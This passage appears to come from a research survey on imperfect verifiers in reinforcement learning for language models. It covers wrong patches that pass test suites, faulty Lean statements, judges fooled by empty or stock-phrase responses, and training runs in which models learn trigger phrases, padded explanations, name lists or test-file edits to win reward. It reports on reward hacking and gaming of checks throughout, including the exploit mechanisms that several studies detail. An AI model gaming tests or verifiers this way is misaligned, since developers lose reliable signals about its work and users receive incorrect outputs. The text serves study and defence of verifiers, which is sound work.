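The tests were the same in every row, so the hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The last row is closest to reinforcement learning, because a generator in training wouldn't normally see the developers' fix. The stricter column matters because a patch that behaves differently may still be a valid solution. The sample was small, with 49 tasks from only two software projects.

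Some exploits detected when a test was calling them and behaved correctly only then. Others returned the exact value that a test expected. But when Sonnet 5.5 hadn't seen the real fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" matched that fix. If a bug needs only a small correction, fixing it may be the easiest way to pass the tests.

The first version of Rajan's study, from June 2026, counted 14 hackable tasks, or about 29%, and Gupta and Joshi's survey uses that figure. The comparison with the real fix changed this result, because three of the 14 tasks had accepted only the correct fix.

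These attackers were trying to cheat, but Rajan also examined patches from models that had only been asked to fix bugs. The patches came from a public training set whose makers had kept only those that passed the tests. Of 873 patches whose text differed from the real fix, 19.4% gave a different result from it on a case described in the bug report. Many of the differences were harmless, and a reviewing model classified 6.9% of the 873 as wrong fixes. Combining its labels with those of a second model gives a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. The same procedure gave 5.4% for another training set and 2.3% for a third, and no person checked any of the labels.

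Test suites also reject correct programs. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many that do, but it looked only at problems that models often failed, where such tests are likely to be common. Wrong patches that pass are likewise common in a study that asks a model to write them, so neither audit shows which kind of error is more frequent overall.

Both kinds of flaw can survive an effort to clean up a benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. The benchmark's maintainers then spent 404 hours repairing or removing tasks. Rajan sampled 100 tasks from the new version and had Sonnet 5.5 attack each one twice, once without seeing the tests and once after reading them. Sonnet 5.5 got a wrong patch past the tests on 23 of the 100 tasks.

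### Repairing the tests

Rajan also tried to automate the repairs. A language model wrote new tests intended to fail on a known exploit, and a program ran each test on the developers' correct fix and discarded those that failed. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the fix, and keeping them would have replaced false positives with false negatives. A judge then decided whether each remaining test would block the exploit.

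The whole procedure cost $3.60 in model calls. In the June version, Rajan relied on the judge's verdicts and reported that the procedure had repaired 9 of 11 tasks. Rajan later ran the tests on the exploits and could confirm repairs for at most 2 of the 8 tasks that were really hackable. This was partly because a software error had given the procedure the wrong exploits to block, but the judge was also unreliable. Across all versions of the experiment, running the tests settled 61 of the judge's verdicts that a test blocked an exploit, and 30 of those verdicts were wrong.

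Here, running the code was a much better check than asking a model to reason about it. In later work, Rajan accepted a new test only if the correct patch passed it and the wrong patch failed it. This produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches found in the first training set. Each test blocks a known wrong patch, but a generator may still find another wrong patch that passes.

### Formal proofs of the wrong statement

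Lean's kernel, the small program that checks its proofs, is much more reliable than a test suite. But it checks a proof against a formal statement, which somebody has translated from an ordinary mathematical problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) looked for errors in the formal statements of five widely used sets of Lean problems.

Some errors come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing a number by zero also gives 0. A formula that looks right on paper can therefore be false in Lean, or mean something else. Other translations leave out a condition or cover only half of the original problem. A few contain contradictory assumptions, which makes them trivial to prove because anything follows from a contradiction.

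Automatic checks flagged 4,833 possible faults in about 10,300 statements. Many flags are only warnings, such as a division with no stated guarantee that the divisor isn't zero, so this isn't an error rate. The total also counts several versions of the same problem sets. The checks proved that 398 of the faults were real. Half of those came from one set that declared statements as axioms, which would let a prover cite a statement as its own proof.

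Faulty statements can make a prover look worse or better than it is. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. Two proving models had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. In a different problem set, correcting overly weak statements lowered the models' scores. In training, an impossible statement wastes compute, while an overly weak one rewards the model for proving something easier than intended.

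Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe a fault that nobody noticed until a model benefited from it. The AI system Aristotle solved a formal version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that version was weaker than the original and had a trivial proof.

The software around the kernel can also fail. A bug in older versions of Lean let one command report success even though the kernel had not checked a proof. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

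Language models can help compare a formal statement with the original problem, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. People still have to decide which warnings are real, but only once per problem, no matter how many proofs the kernel then checks.

### Judges and answers without content

A judge with a reference answer only has to decide whether a response agrees with it. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges ten responses that contained no answer, and tried them on five sets of questions. Some were a single punctuation mark, and others were stock phrases of the kind that introduce a solution. The table compares the results with the same judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a standard test with ordinary responses.

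| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Empty responses accepted, average | Empty responses accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Llama3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o were almost equally accurate on ordinary responses, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty ones more than four times as often. It also did much worse on empty responses than the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. An audit that used only ordinary responses would not have revealed this weakness. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to current models.

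Common ways of making judges more careful had mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues asked for reasoning before each verdict and took the majority of five verdicts, Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose to 40.4%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked better, reducing Qwen2.5-72B's rate on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps the judge had been solving the question itself and approving its own answer, as the verifiers studied by Zhou and colleagues often did. But on open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

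Huang and colleagues tested a wider range of misleading answers, including meaningless text and unsupported claims that the answer was right. One mathematics model accepted 77.9% of the answers of one kind. Judges that write out their reasoning generally accepted misleading answers more often than xVerify, a verifier trained to output only a verdict. In the paper's main results, the larger version of xVerify accepted at most 1.1% of any kind. Written reasoning may give a misleading answer more chances to influence the verdict.

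The team also trained its own verifier. After training, it recognised 62% of the correct answers that a rule-based matcher had missed, up from 49%, but misleading opening phrases fooled it 35.0% of the time, up from 21.7%. Training can also make a verifier harder to fool. Zhao and colleagues included examples similar to empty responses in a judge's training data, and the judge then almost never accepted empty responses.

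A model used as a verifier can be too strict rather than too lenient. Gupta and Joshi mention a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

### Fuzzing a verifier

Software engineers often look for bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on large numbers of odd or broken inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to verifiers. A program generates altered outputs for a task whose correctness is known, such as a solution that contradicts itself, and runs each output through both the verifier under test and a stricter one. If only the stricter verifier rejects a wrong output, the developer has found a possible exploit and can add a check.

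Ray demonstrated the method on verifiers with deliberate bugs. These verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong commands to other software and 56% of the wrong programs. Because Ray planted the bugs, these rates don't estimate the error rates of real verifiers. The effects of the repairs are more useful. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the accepted wrong mathematics answers from 100 of 120 to 28, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the rest. The program verifier had accepted programs that printed the right text, even if the function didn't work. Fixing this cut the false positives from 55 of 100 to 26, and adding hidden tests removed the rest.

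Ray also ran three existing tools on some of the same cases. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right value without giving it as the final answer. Whether these count as errors depends on how strict the designer wants the verifier to be. Another tool accepted none of 80 wrong commands, but it had been unable to read any of them. An auditor therefore also needs to record how often a verifier returns a verdict.

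### What a clean audit leaves open

Ray's strict verifiers accepted no wrong outputs, but Ray points out that this holds only for the outputs the program generated. Suppose a flaw makes a verifier accept one in 10,000 wrong outputs. An audit of 1,000 randomly chosen wrong outputs would have about a 90% chance of missing the flaw. If half of the roughly 5.3 million outputs in a training run like DeepSeek's were wrong, the verifier would reward more than 250 wrong outputs.

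A deliberate search can find more flaws in a grader than random sampling, but it can also miss flaws. Rajan had an AI agent attack the graders of 61 scientific tasks, with an hour for each and no access to the grading code. It found no wrong output that passed. Rajan then took correct outputs for 40 tasks and damaged them in known ways, for example by scaling the numbers or adding noise. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong, including four that the agent had attacked without success. The agent had been looking for shortcuts, but these graders had tolerances that were too loose or didn't read part of the output.

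Testing a judge against a fixed list of attacks can make it look safer than it is. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers searched for new attacks among the words a judge was itself likely to produce. For 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set, they found attacks that made the judge accept more than 90% of wrong answers. More realistic attacks succeeded less often.

An audit can also find flaws that training never exploits. Huang and colleagues found one small judge easy to fool, but the model they trained against it didn't learn to fool it. They suspect that the model was too weak. Auditing outputs from the model about to be trained gives a more relevant estimate. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 16 samples per task were enough to predict which test suites would reward wrong code. But those samples come from the model before training changes it.

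An audit before training can leave much work to do. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning with collective rewards, the team checked its tasks and verifiers before training and kept auditing them as the models improved. It made 305 fixes across 114 collections of task code during the run. Some public task sets had left the correct solution where the model could read it, for example in a project's version history.

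## Training experiments with known verifier errors

Researchers can find a verifier's errors by auditing it, but they have to train a model to learn how those errors affect it. In most such experiments, as in the coding runs of Rad and colleagues, researchers corrupt a trusted verifier's scores in a known way and use the original verifier to measure the true reward.

### Randomly flipped rewards

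In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B on 374 basic Python tasks with three unit tests each. An output's score was mainly the share of tests it passed. Each time a task came up, there was a set probability, the flip rate, that the team would invert every test result for the whole group of outputs. Without flips, the model's score on 90 separate tasks rose from 0.487 to 0.890. At flip rates of up to 20%, it finished within 1 percentage point of that, and at 30%, 2 points lower. The losses were much larger at 40% and above. These estimates are uncertain. At a flip rate of 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 points worse than training without flips to 1.8 points better.

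GRPO's advantage formula explains much of this tolerance. Inverting every score in a group reverses the sign of every advantage A, so at a flip rate of p the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At 20%, the updates still point the right way on average, with 60% of their usual strength.

At a rate of 10%, flipping the scores of single outputs reduced the model's best score to 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole-group flips and 0.900 without flips, although only two runs tested single-output flips. A group of eight correct outputs illustrates a possible reason for the difference. Flipping the whole group leaves all eight scores equal, so the model learns nothing from it. Flipping one output's score gives that correct program an advantage of −2.65, so training makes it less likely.

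In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for a chosen share of mathematics questions. Gupta and Joshi give the main results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. At 50%, where Youden's J is 0, it did not improve. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts only slower learning. The rate of random error at which training fails therefore also depends on the model.

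### Answer keys that repeat the model's mistakes

In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did almost as well when trained entirely on its own wrong answers as when trained on correct ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang examined 20 of these wrong answers and found that 8 were actually correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and the program that compared answers had missed some equivalent forms. After checking the data more fully, Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the answers, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

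They then trained the same model on the remaining wrong labels. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct labels, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two other sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. As they raised the share of wrong labels from 10% to 100%, the average drop in score grew from 1.5 to 9.8 points.

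Zhu and Kang attribute the damage to a loop in which training reinforces the model's existing mistakes. The wrong labels were answers the model already tended to give, so it earned a 149% higher average reward on them than on correct labels. Its outputs also became less varied, and it solved fewer problems than the untrained model when each had several attempts at a problem.

These results are compatible with those of Plesner and Lv because the errors differ, as Gupta and Joshi also conclude. When flips are random and redrawn each time, a correct answer still receives more reward on average than a wrong one if the flip rate is below half. Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions, which rewards every wrong answer to a flipped question equally. A wrong label also rejects every correct answer, but it always rewards the same wrong one. If a share b of the model's wrong answers match the label,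 J is −b for that question, and in many cases the model can already produce the rewarded answer.

The losses are also closer in size than the papers' titles suggest. With half the labels wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five other training algorithms, including one that corrects for noise and was given the true error rate. All five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points behind ordinary GRPO with correct labels. In Lv's experiment with 40% flips, the loss was 3.8 points, although the models and settings differed.

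Errors in a real answer key did similar damage. Zhu and Kang took 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions that a model must translate into database queries, and corrected by hand the 372 that contained errors. On a test set that other researchers had corrected, five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected examples.

### Gains from random rewards

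Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which have a J of 0. Its score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse with random rewards.

Researchers disagree about why random rewards can improve a model. Shao and colleagues suggested that the limit on the size of each update favours habits the model already has, such as writing out its reasoning as code. Another explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. Given 60% of a problem's text, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.60% of MATH-500, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.80%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic. Correct rewards produced clear gains, while random and wrong rewards produced marginal, unstable gains or none. *Mirage or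 Method?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on how well a model already fits the task, because random rewards also helped on some logic puzzles that suited the models.

A model can improve on a familiar benchmark for reasons unrelated to the verifier. Lv's result for Qwen2.5-7B is therefore weaker evidence that training tolerates verifier errors, especially since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with fewer flips. The problem is widespread, since 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model.

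### Planted systematic errors

Randomly flipping a verifier's verdicts can't represent an error that the generator learns to trigger. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in a verifier for arithmetic problems like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models for up to 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four outputs per problem. A program can compute every answer, so they knew the true reward throughout.

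The table shows the average success rate per attempt on 500 new problems after training. Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% when sampled with the same randomness as in training.

| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
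| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

False negatives mostly delayed learning, because the models could find another way to present a correct answer. Even when the verifier rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector. Random rejections also delayed learning, though OLMo was still well behind after 500 steps when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers.

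Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, nearly every output passed by about step 50. GRPO then had almost no differences between scores to learn from, and performance plateaued. The effect was similar when the verifier rewarded the word "Certainly". The model opened with the word and usually went on to solve the problem properly. When the verifier rewarded "python", the model learned to write code-like text followed by an invented result, and its ability to solve the problems collapsed.

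To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^{*}$$

where S_t is the set of outputs containing the trigger t, and A*_i is the advantage that output i would have with a perfect verifier. C is positive if outputs containing the trigger tend to be better than the others for the same problem. The team then trained OLMo separately with each of 51 three-word phrases as the trigger. Four examples show the pattern.

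| Trigger | Outputs containing it at the start | C | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Common phrases associated with bad answers tended to cause collapse. With "reason step by" as the trigger, the model just repeated its instructions. Rarer phrases associated with bad answers tended to disappear, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier. Phrases associated with good answers usually led to a plateau, because the model used them while solving the problem.

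A low error rate at the start did not prevent collapse. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues first used a verifier that accepted approximate answers, whether too high or too low, and training reached a plateau. They then halved the accepted range by allowing errors in only one direction. This verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training had a worse outcome and could collapse. They suggest that the one-sided reward trained the model to overestimate or underestimate systematically.

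The same flaw can affect two models differently. A version of Qwen2.5-1.5B already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so that flaw had no effect. But it was already good at getting close to the right answer, and accepting near misses made its performance collapse at most of the tolerances tested. Making an exploit less reliable helped the original models. When "python" triggered acceptance only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely, and at 50% the models stopped using the exploit. This fits the earlier calculation that training favours an exploit only while it passes more often than honest attempts, which succeed about 90% of the time by the end of clean training.

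The team also tested whether occasional use of an oracle would help. When they used it for one step in ten, training was delayed instead of plateauing. With "python" as the trigger, this only slowed the collapse, and they had to use the oracle at every other step to prevent it. Even then, the model usually kept producing the trigger, but it learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier accepted nearly everything, so its rewards gave the model almost no training signal, while the oracle steps still rewarded correct answers.

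Delay, plateau and collapse also appeared in repeat runs and in a model with 32 billion parameters. But these experiments used planted verifier errors on simple arithmetic, and real verifiers can have several flaws that interact.

### An exact oracle for explanations

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) looked for an audit that could predict these outcomes. They used authorization policies, which are lists of rules for when software may carry out an action. The model had to explain a decision by naming the features that determined it, such as the user's role or a message's destination. There were ten features and 124,416 possible cases, so a program could find every minimal set of features that was enough to determine each decision. The true reward was high if an explanation included such a set and little else.

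The team degraded the exact verifier in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each version. The true reward started at 0.731. Where the table gives two figures, they come from separate runs.

| Verifier | Flaw | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact oracle | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Stale policy | One rule is missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model judge | A model identifies the features named | 0.865 |
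| Coarse categories | Related features count as the same | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the decision | 0.714 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Random misreading | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only that the named features settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

The sufficiency verifier produced the clearest reward hacking. Suppose a rule blocks messages that send a password to an outside address. An explanation that names those two features and six irrelevant ones still contains enough information to determine the decision, so this verifier gives it the maximum reward. The model learned to name more and more features. In one run, the verifier reward reached 0.940 on 96 new cases while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

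The outcome-only verifier failed differently, because nearly every output stated the right decision. In 137 of the 150 steps, all the outputs in each group got the same score, so the model learned nothing from those steps. Random misreading weakened the training signal but did little harm at a rate of 5%. The stale policy, coarse categories and judge had little effect, because the scores usually put explanations in the right order even when the scores themselves were wrong.

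The audit needs no trained model. The researchers wrote explanations with known faults and measured each verifier's selection error, which is how often it scored the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counted as half. The selection error was 0.504 for the outcome-only verifier, about the same as guessing, and 0.208 for the sufficiency verifier. The researchers also recorded whether each verifier's scores were too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic), and used a short trial run to measure how often the scores in a group differed. These measurements indicate whether a run is likely to have padding, a lack of signal, diluted signal or no serious problem.

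At the start of training, the judge's scores averaged 0.884, against a true reward of 0.731, so the team informally expected reward hacking. But the audit found a selection error of only 0.090 and slightly pessimistic scores. In a single run, the model trained with the judge matched those trained on the exact oracle.

For the first set of experiments, the loss of true reward compared with the exact oracle was approximately

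$$\text{loss} \approx \beta s u$$

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps in which scores differed. The coefficient β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. The team fitted this formula after those runs, so it only became a prediction when they repeated the experiments with different software, hardware and models.

The general pattern held in these repetitions. The sufficiency verifier caused a loss in all ten, and in seven the loss was more than two standard errors from zero. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage for a given selection error. But the coefficients differed from the original ones. The sufficiency verifier's losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiments. Differences in the size of the trained component, numerical precision and amount of training did not explain the gap. One weak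 model became much more vulnerable after extra preparation for the task, which suggests that a generator needs some competence before it can exploit a verifier.

An overall score can also hide the damage. In tests on real authorization policies, the model trained on the sufficiency verifier still named almost every feature. The share of its named features that were relevant tied for the lowest of any version, but it got the highest combined score because that score rewarded broad answers on these policies.

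### Judge accuracy and the direction of training

A judge's overall accuracy predicts the result of training less precisely than an audit of how it ranks outputs. Gupta and Joshi describe a training experiment from VerifyBench, a benchmark for judges. Training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

If half the answers in such a benchmark are correct, 81% accuracy corresponds to a J of 0.62, which would be high enough if the errors were random. The judges' errors were therefore probably systematic, or more common on the trained model's outputs than on the benchmark. The gap between 81% and 92% is also too wide to establish precisely how accurate a judge must be.

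Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with judges that predicted whether a program would pass them. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the generator's score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, even as the scores the judge gave it rose. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct outputs, but a smaller share of the outputs the 4-billion-parameter judge accepted were correct. That may explain the difference, though each judge was used in only one run and the two judges graded different outputs.

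### Exploits on one task and exploits on many

Real test suites have systematic false positives too, but these false positives did not cause a collapse in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Its author fixed the main hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. The experiment had five pairs of training runs. Every run trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 250 Python tasks for 400 steps. One run in each pair used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 generated tests per task.

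The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On new tasks, though, models trained with those tests scored 0.20 points lower than models trained with the extra tests, and the upper limit of the estimated gap was 0.75 points. A review of all 2,821 outputs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones found that about 48% were wrong. In the rest, the extra tests were at fault or the case was less clear.

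Training did not make these errors more common, even in runs twice as long. The models had already produced the same kinds of wrong program before training. Two other small models gave broadly similar results. Larger models might find exploits that these models did not, and 800 steps is far fewer than the 10,400 in DeepSeek's main run.

One possible reason for the difference from the "python" experiment is that a wrong program usually passes the tests for only one task, while "python" passed on every problem. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) isolated this factor with a tiny model that learned 64 multiplication problems. With only 100 possible answers, they could calculate the exact probability of each one. The verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer per problem. In some runs the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, and in others many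 problems shared the same one.

Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong on average. After training with a different wrong answer for each problem, this fell to 2.5% and the model's accuracy was 97.4%. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, 16.0% of accepted answers were wrong after training and accuracy was 84.0%. The verifier's error rate was the same in both cases.

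The difference arises because the same parameters produce the answers to all the problems. Suppose the verifier accepts 11 as the answer to 3 × 4 but not to any other problem. Training on 3 × 4 makes 11 more likely, but training on the other 63 problems makes it less likely whenever the model gives 11 as an answer to them. These updates also affect the answer to 3 × 4. If the verifier accepts 11 for every problem, training on the other problems doesn't make it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, it no longer mattered whether the problems shared a wrong answer.

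In a simplified version of the analysis, a wrong answer shared across problems becomes more common if the verifier accepts it at a higher rate than it accepts the model's answers overall. A wrong answer that passes on 60% of problems would therefore spread while the model's overall pass rate is 50%, and decline once that rate reaches 80%.

The results varied with the training settings. In the ten runs where all problems shared a wrong answer, its final share of accepted answers ranged from 2% to 56%. With GRPO, that share rose by 66 percentage points on average. At very high learning rates, even wrong answers that passed on only one problem became more common. The model had 101,706 parameters, and the researchers planted the errors themselves. Their explanation of the conflicting results from larger models is a hypothesis.

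They also compared two ways of repairing a verifier that had both kinds of flaw. One removed a wrong answer shared by all the problems, and the other removed the same number of errors that each affected one problem. Accuracy was 98.7% after removing the shared answer and 90.9% after the other repair. At a higher learning rate, the gap averaged 38 percentage points. The verifier reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so monitoring it would not have shown that one repair had worked much better than the other.

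## Training experiments that test repairs

A developer who finds a flaw in a verifier can fix it and audit the verifier again, but other flaws may appear only when a model trains against the verifier. Few researchers have tested repairs by training a model against the repaired verifier. Of the studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, only seven tried a defence against exploits during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Two defences described earlier, frequent use of an oracle and Moya and colleagues' audits of accepted outputs, need a second verifier that is already reliable.

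### Checking an answer on a relabelled task

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) removed an exploit by changing what the verifier checks. In their puzzles, a model reads descriptions of several trains and their cars, with each train labeled eastbound or westbound, and must write a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier applies the rule to the listed trains and accepts it if every train gets the right label. It doesn't compare the rule with an answer key because the same rule can take many forms.

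A model can pass this check without finding a rule, by listing the eastbound trains by name. Some answers were explicit lists, and others were lists that looked like rules, such as one that sends a train east if it has any of ten named cars.

The repaired verifier gives every train and car a new name, keeps colours and other properties the same, and applies the model's answer to the renamed puzzle. A rule about red cars still gives the right labels, but a list of the old names fails because those names no longer appear in the puzzle.

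The team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with each verifier, and scored both copies with both verifiers. In the run with the original verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The original verifier's score then kept climbing while the renaming verifier's score levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the run with the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

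This is good evidence that the repair removed the incentive to list names, though it comes from one run per verifier. It doesn't rule out other exploits, such as listing every property of each eastbound train instead of finding a rule. Such an answer can still pass after renaming, so the gap would stay near zero even if the model learned to produce it. Testing the answer on extra trains would expose many of these lists.

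Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 puzzles to existing models. GPT-5 nano passed the original check with a list on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, while GPT-5 did so on one and GPT-4o on none. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained these models, so a comparison between two open models is more informative. Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters never used the shortcut, but version 3.1, which had more reinforcement learning, used it on 13 puzzles. Across all models, about 90% of the lists came from the harder half of the puzzles. This fits the earlier calculation that exploits help most where honest attempts rarely succeed.

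The repair is possible because the answer is a general rule, which the verifier can apply to a new case, and because the designer knows how the change should affect the result. Many programming tasks have both features. In the earlier task of finding the second-largest distinct number, adding 100 to every number in a list must add 100 to the answer. A program that only returns stored answers for the test lists would fail on the shifted lists. But the program that doesn't remove duplicates would still pass, because shifting a list creates no duplicates. A bare final answer such as "42" can't be applied to another case, and nobody can state exactly how changing an essay question should change an essay's score.

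### Retraining a judge on its failures

Developers can train a language-model verifier to reject wrong outputs that it used to accept. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) did this with Qwen3-30B, a judge that compares a response with a reference answer. It found the failures with the search for new attacks described earlier, then trained the judge on 10,000 examples. Half were wrong answers, and the other half were correct answers in untidy formats, which taught the judge not to reject everything unusual.

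To test the repair, they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model against the original judge and against the retrained one, with ten runs per judge on each of two sets of math problems. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong outputs out of 8,000.

| Problems | Judge | Collapsed runs | Wrong outputs accepted, median | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Original | 5 of 10 | 168 | 15.4% |
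| MATH | Retrained | 0 of 10 | 40 | 19.0% |
| GSM8K | Original | 3 of 10 | 86 | 6.2% |
| GSM8K | Retrained | 0 of 10 | 17 | 12.8% |

Most of the wrong outputs that the original judge accepted were empty. With the retrained judge, accepted empty outputs fell from 11,594 to 74 across the 20 runs, even though its training data contained no attacks of this kind. The repair therefore generalised to an exploit that the generator had found on its own. In two of the ten MATH runs, however, outputs still shrank to fewer than 30 words on average.

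The retrained judges still had weaknesses when Li and colleagues repeated the search on two other language models with a different random sample of problems. The search produced 3,954 new attacks, and at least one of them got past the retrained Qwen3-30B on 10.25% of problems. For the other retrained judges, the figure ranged from 8.75% to 31%. These rates overstate the danger in training, since a problem counts if even one of the thousands of attacks succeeds, and each attack replaces the whole response. The team found no attack that worked when they searched among the outputs that two of the retrained judges were themselves likely to produce. They didn't retrain the judges a second time, so the experiment can't show whether repeated rounds would eventually remove the weaknesses.

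Another experiment by the same team shows why a repair needs a training run as well as an audit. The team tested a different verifier with attacks found by searching other models, and it accepted at least one attack on no more than 4% of problems. But all five training runs against it collapsed. When a response broke off before giving an answer, this verifier tended to supply an answer in its own reasoning and then approve the response.

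### Patching one flaw after another

Sometimes a single patch is enough, at least for the length of the experiment. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, used its verifier as a reward, and the agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, which confused the judge inside the verifier. The paper then added a general check on message style, and the agent did no further reward hacking in the next training runs.

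Longer experiments are less encouraging. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) alternates training and patching for 100 rounds in five simulated settings whose rules contain loopholes. The model's best scores came early, but the total number of loopholes it had found kept growing until the end. Many of the patches prohibited the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism intact, so a slightly different version still worked. This is a hard case for patching because the patches added constraints without correcting the reward itself.

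Searches by attacking models show the same problem. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports exploits in 22% of 1,860 tasks, with several independent exploits in some tasks. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) alternates between an attacker and a repairer because blocking one exploit pushes the attacker to find others. The loop stops when the attacker finds no more exploits or the budget runs out. Even then, a model trained against the repaired verifier may find exploits that the attacker missed.

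### Exploits inherited from earlier training

A generator may learn an exploit before reinforcement learning begins. Developers often first train it to imitate a stronger model's solutions, keeping only those that pass the verifier. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a few of those solutions are hacks. The task is to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the file containing the test. The verifier reward is 1 if the test passes, while the true reward depends on whether the expression solves the original problem.

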